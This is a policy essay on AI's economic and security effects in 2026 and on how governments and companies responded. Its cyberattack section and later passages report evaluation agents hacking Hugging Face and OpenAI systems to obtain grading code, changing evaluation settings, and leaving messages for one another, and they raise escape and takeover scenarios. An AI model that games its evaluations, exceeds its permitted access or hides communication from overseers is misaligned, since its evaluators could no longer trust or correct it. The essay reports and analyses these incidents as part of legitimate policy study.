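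Before any adjustments, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The relative fall shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work, which is small enough to be chance. Graduates' prospects may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of its effect.

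In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern in government records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12 percent in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Interest-rate changes might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately, which seems too soon for AI to have replaced many people, since only 3.7 percent of businesses were using AI to produce anything even ten months after the release. Some employers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do.

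A study from Denmark raises the most serious doubt, because it compares workplaces that adopted AI with workplaces that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay. Young people's employment in those occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The records end in December 2024, before companies had today's agents, so the study cannot rule out a later effect. It also found that where employers encouraged chatbots and provided both tools and training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

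Declines like this have also happened without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) measures how far young people's employment in exposed industries fell relative to that of older workers and to other industries. The recent fall was about 16 percent, compared with 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods, and apparently did not this time.

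In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment rate in the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for jobs. The rate should have risen if AI had shut large numbers of them out of work. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively searching. However, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in these figures.

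Employment across all ages is shrinking in some occupations exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Those occupations account for about 10 million jobs, so they have about 100,000 fewer jobs than if they had grown at the overall rate.

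Companies' own explanations for layoffs are weaker evidence. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. According to Lichtenberg, another count peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 by October. A steady replacement of people by software would be unlikely to produce such a sharp drop. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others shrink through unannounced hiring freezes. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs beyond the normal trend since 2022, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

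AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has established by how much. Any such effect required only AI that can do part of a junior employee's work, not AI that can improve itself. Institutions have been slow even to measure such effects. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors published the first version of their study in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

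### Cyberattacks and cryptography

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, is the best evidence that a serious incident can come before fully automated AI research. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation and less to steal the answers. Five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to a company account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

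This was an actual break-in, but METR studied how the agents behaved, not what the attack cost. OpenAI was also running a very large number of agents on security tasks, which few criminals could afford to do. The attack required hacking skill and some coordination, much less than inventing better AI would require. It did not depend on self-improving AI, though AI's help with coding may have led to models capable of the attack sooner. METR published its findings within weeks, but California did not sue OpenAI until 16 November, four months after the attack.

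The other major security event is still mostly a warning. On 5 December 2026, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery valid and says it concerns algorithms now in use. Neither the companies nor the agency saw an immediate threat to the public. The price of bitcoin fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported, according to the news site Bloomingbit, that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

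Finding new weaknesses in widely used cryptography is research, so this case does not fit the idea that causing harm takes less ability than doing research. A model that can find such weaknesses may also be able to do a good deal of AI research. This dangerous ability existed inside AI companies before outsiders knew about it, which has the benefit of giving defenders time to act.

On 2 December, three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. These quick responses were possible because the US government had already published the newer standards in 2024, after eight years of work, to protect against future quantum computers.

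### Music and search

AI-generated music shows that AI content can do less damage than its volume suggests. The streaming service Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 in January 2025. On peak days, they are more than half of all uploads. But they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, typically because bots play the tracks to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2 percent of streams and 85 percent of that is fraud, real people listening to AI tracks account for 0.3 percent of all streams.

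The measured harm on Deezer is therefore mostly attempted fraud, though these figures depend on Deezer's own detection software, which may miss some tracks. The fraud needs only modest technology, because bots will play a track regardless of its quality. Deezer began labelling AI music in mid-2025, within months of its first count, and it keeps such tracks out of its recommendations. It could do this without waiting for a law because it controls its own platform.

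AI may be harming news publishers, who need readers to visit their sites. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, July 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary 1 percent of the time.

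Pew did not assign the summaries at random, and Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle, so people might have clicked less on those searches even without them. Readers may also benefit from getting an answer without opening another page, if it is correct. This requires only a model that can summarise a few web pages. The European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025, 19 months after the company introduced the summaries in the United States.

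### Borrowing and electricity

Some of AI's effects come from the money that companies spend on it. Lichtenberg puts global corporate investment related to AI at more than $1 trillion in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that data centres have driven up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software has become more expensive too, and together these increases have raised overall inflation, so people pay for the AI boom even if they never use AI. The paper finds only small effects on productivity so far.

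The Bank of England worries about what would happen if the boom ended. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". To see how financing can be circular, suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

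The Bank's warning is not a forecast of a crash, and the largest cloud companies have big profits from other businesses to repay their debts with. The danger depends on what investors expect, not on AI having any particular ability, and it would be greatest if AI improved more slowly than they hoped. A crash could delay an intelligence explosion, because AI companies would have less money for chips.

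Electricity demand is already rising, but the biggest figures are projections. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 2 percent of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, November 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). That would be growth of about 16 percent a year.

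The strain is local because companies build data centres close together. The agency says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and that companies will not build all of them. Data centres have already raised electricity costs in the eastern United States. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, pays power plants in advance to be available, and electricity customers ultimately cover these payments. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that data centres had added $9.3 billion to one year's payments. Part of that increase came from data centres that had not yet been built, because PJM buys capacity based on forecast demand.

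## Whether early disruptions help society prepare

Disruptions before an intelligence explosion could serve as a warning. An attack by badly controlled AI agents, for example, may persuade governments to act before a far more capable system does something worse. But early disruptions can also exhaust people, intensify competition or lead people to guard against the wrong danger. The disruptions of 2026 allow a rough test of both ideas.

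### What smaller shocks can teach

People discover a technology's problems largely by using it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people much or carry out cyberattacks. Trying to fix these problems in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can look for the causes while the damage is still small.

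This kind of learning needs models of intermediate ability, and Ord warned that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from them. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and ability on some measure doubles in that time. Society would see ten models on the way to a thousandfold gain, and could discover a problem in the third before the tenth arrived. If progress ran ten times as fast and the company kept to its schedule, the next model would bring the whole gain at once. One of the restrictions Ord lists, a limit on monthly capability gains, would restore the smaller steps.

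### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes a practical version of the optimistic case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model with some dangerous ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but because the cost of AI falls, a laptop with a good gaming chip may be enough a couple of years later. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

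Trying to permanently stop anyone from having such an ability would become steadily more intrusive. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had also argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling AI development gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

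Toner would use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power companies improve their security. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a dangerous model or by forecasting its abilities earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI created such a buffer in December 2026, when they told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before announcing them.

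The lag between closed and open models may be too short for society to prepare. If open models are four months behind the best closed ones, a hospital that needs a year to replace its computers will not be ready when open models catch up. If both open and closed developers began to progress ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about 12 days. If only one company sped up, the lag would grow, but defenders would not know what to prepare for if the company did so secretly.

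Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if several threats arrived within a few years. She is also much less hopeful about AI that escapes human control, because people have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### Why a warning might not help

An incident that does little damage can make people feel safer. In research on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less careful after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful if they saw it as one that almost did. Amodei worries that people will react in the first way to the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and cost little.

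Warnings can also make people less trusting of later ones. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, which made later warnings easier to mock. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that people can worry about several AI risks at once, but legislators who have just spent a year on one AI law may be reluctant to start another. Serious AI incidents have been public for only a few months, so it is hard to tell how strong this effect is.

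A frightening demonstration can also speed up a race. A model that finds previously unknown security flaws endangers some governments, but others will want it. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI testing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026).

Lessons from early disruptions may not carry over to stronger systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company could sensibly isolate its test environments better and search for agents that leave messages for one another. But a more capable group of agents might find another way out of the test environments and hide its messages. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's equipment.

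People also have to act on what they learn. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On the day of the report, OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

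Two announcements mattered most. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, one of at least two companies its agents had hacked. Both dates are from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

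| Response | Date | Time taken | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on advanced models | 2 June 2026 | 8 weeks after the Mythos announcement | Nothing compulsory; it calls for government access up to 30 days before release |
| Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | 10 days after the order | Anthropic had to keep them off the market until 1 July |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | 28 July 2026 | 1 week after OpenAI's disclosure | Nothing; it asks for government support |
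| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | 10 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | Voluntary controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November 2026 | 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | A wait of at least six weeks, which Anthropic imposed on itself |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 12 months from bill to force | Safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
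| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 22 months from bill to force | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | In force from 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits |

Mythos probably helped cause the executive order. In May, when the White House was considering pre-release tests of powerful models, a campaign group called Mythos a "wakeup call" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). But the order ruled out compulsory licensing (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

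The Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal ten days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears, so it seems to have been a precaution rather than a response to an attack.

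The letter followed an incident that may not have caused it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day. Organising that many people in a week would be difficult. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), does not mention OpenAI's agents. It argues for developing tools to slow progress across all companies and countries because the automation of AI research is approaching.

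The link between the incidents and the White House Accord is much clearer. Six companies signed the accord, under which they should make sure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this clause to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

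The state laws have more force, but the incidents did not prompt most of them. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July 2026, after legislators had passed it, so it was probably not a response to OpenAI's disclosure that month. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws called the models' behaviour a "warning shot" and urged AI companies to slow down together. The requirements in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

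The shocks of 2026 quickly led to promises and one improvised ban, but most of the lasting legal duties came from work that had begun earlier. This is evidence for the claim that incidents create support for action. It also suggests that governments respond to a shock mostly with the laws and institutions they already have.

### Pacing and how much time it buys

The attack on Hugging Face changed what at least one company's leader asked for. Amodei gave two reasons for his September proposals, the attack and the faster progress he had seen since the summer. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

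In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

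Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident caused the delay. The July attack may still have contributed indirectly, since it had helped persuade him that companies should slow down.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues while the training run is on hold. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use, a run that starts six weeks late uses the same chips about 24 percent more efficiently.

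Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and 60- to 90-day waits by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

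Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day rule would provide only about four months. This estimate comes from a model with very uncertain inputs, but only a large error would turn four months into two years. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

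### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an explosion begins, because normal policymaking would be too slow once one was under way. Their priorities are to find out how far companies have automated AI research, to develop ways of slowing or steering it, and to help society adapt.

Governments could monitor AI development by requiring companies to report how much research their AI systems do, how fast algorithms are improving, who supervises the systems and what goes wrong. They could also place inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations and large banks.

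Governments could try to slow an intelligence explosion by setting safety conditions for further development or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given time. They could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs. International agreements would need ways to check that nobody was cheating. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents and run war games. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed.

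Governments could adapt by writing emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, using AI safely to speed up their own work, and paying for better defences against engineered viruses. Chan and colleagues also want citizens to have AI tools for detecting and challenging unlawful uses of AI, including by the state.

### Cost, capture, abuse and antitrust

Slowing AI delays its benefits as well as its dangers. If a slowdown postponed a cure by four months, people who might have lived would die. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restricting American models could also help Chinese competitors. Reporting and audits have much smaller downsides, because they need not delay anything unless they reveal a problem.

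The leading companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A $10 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 2 percent of it, but a company with $50 billion only 0.02 percent. New York reduces this problem by applying its rules only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present position is harder to make fair, because it protects whoever is ahead.

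The fear that governments will abuse their powers became more concrete in June, when Washington forced the withdrawal of a frontier AI model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal "arbitrary", though it agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed its "voluntary" framework in August but did not publish it. Secret rules make favouritism hard to detect, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except a favoured one. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models. Lifland also supports the power to block models, but expects people to dispute the judgements whatever the process, because the science of assessing AI risk is still weak.

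Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. A waiting period set by law would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

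### What is worth doing either way

Some measures would be useful even if AI never sped up its own progress. Incident reports would help companies avoid each other's failures, and independent audits would catch ordinary security mistakes. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that governments need investigative powers before the next major incident. Better cyber defences for hospitals and power grids would also help against human criminals, and stockpiles of protective equipment would help in a natural pandemic.

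Long waiting periods and limits on capabilities are harder to justify without a serious chance of an explosion, because their drawbacks are immediate. It makes sense to start developing ways to enforce them and decide later whether to use them. Research on verifying agreements, for example, costs little compared with a halt in development, and nobody could do it in the few weeks an explosion might allow.

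In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan favour investing in society's defences over restricting what companies may release. They think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The June withdrawal seems to meet all three conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite America's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government eventually abandoned those attempts, and the software now protects online banking and shopping.

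They also have a plausible explanation for why governments neglect these defences. A president can act alone to restrict one company, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and water suppliers requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies.
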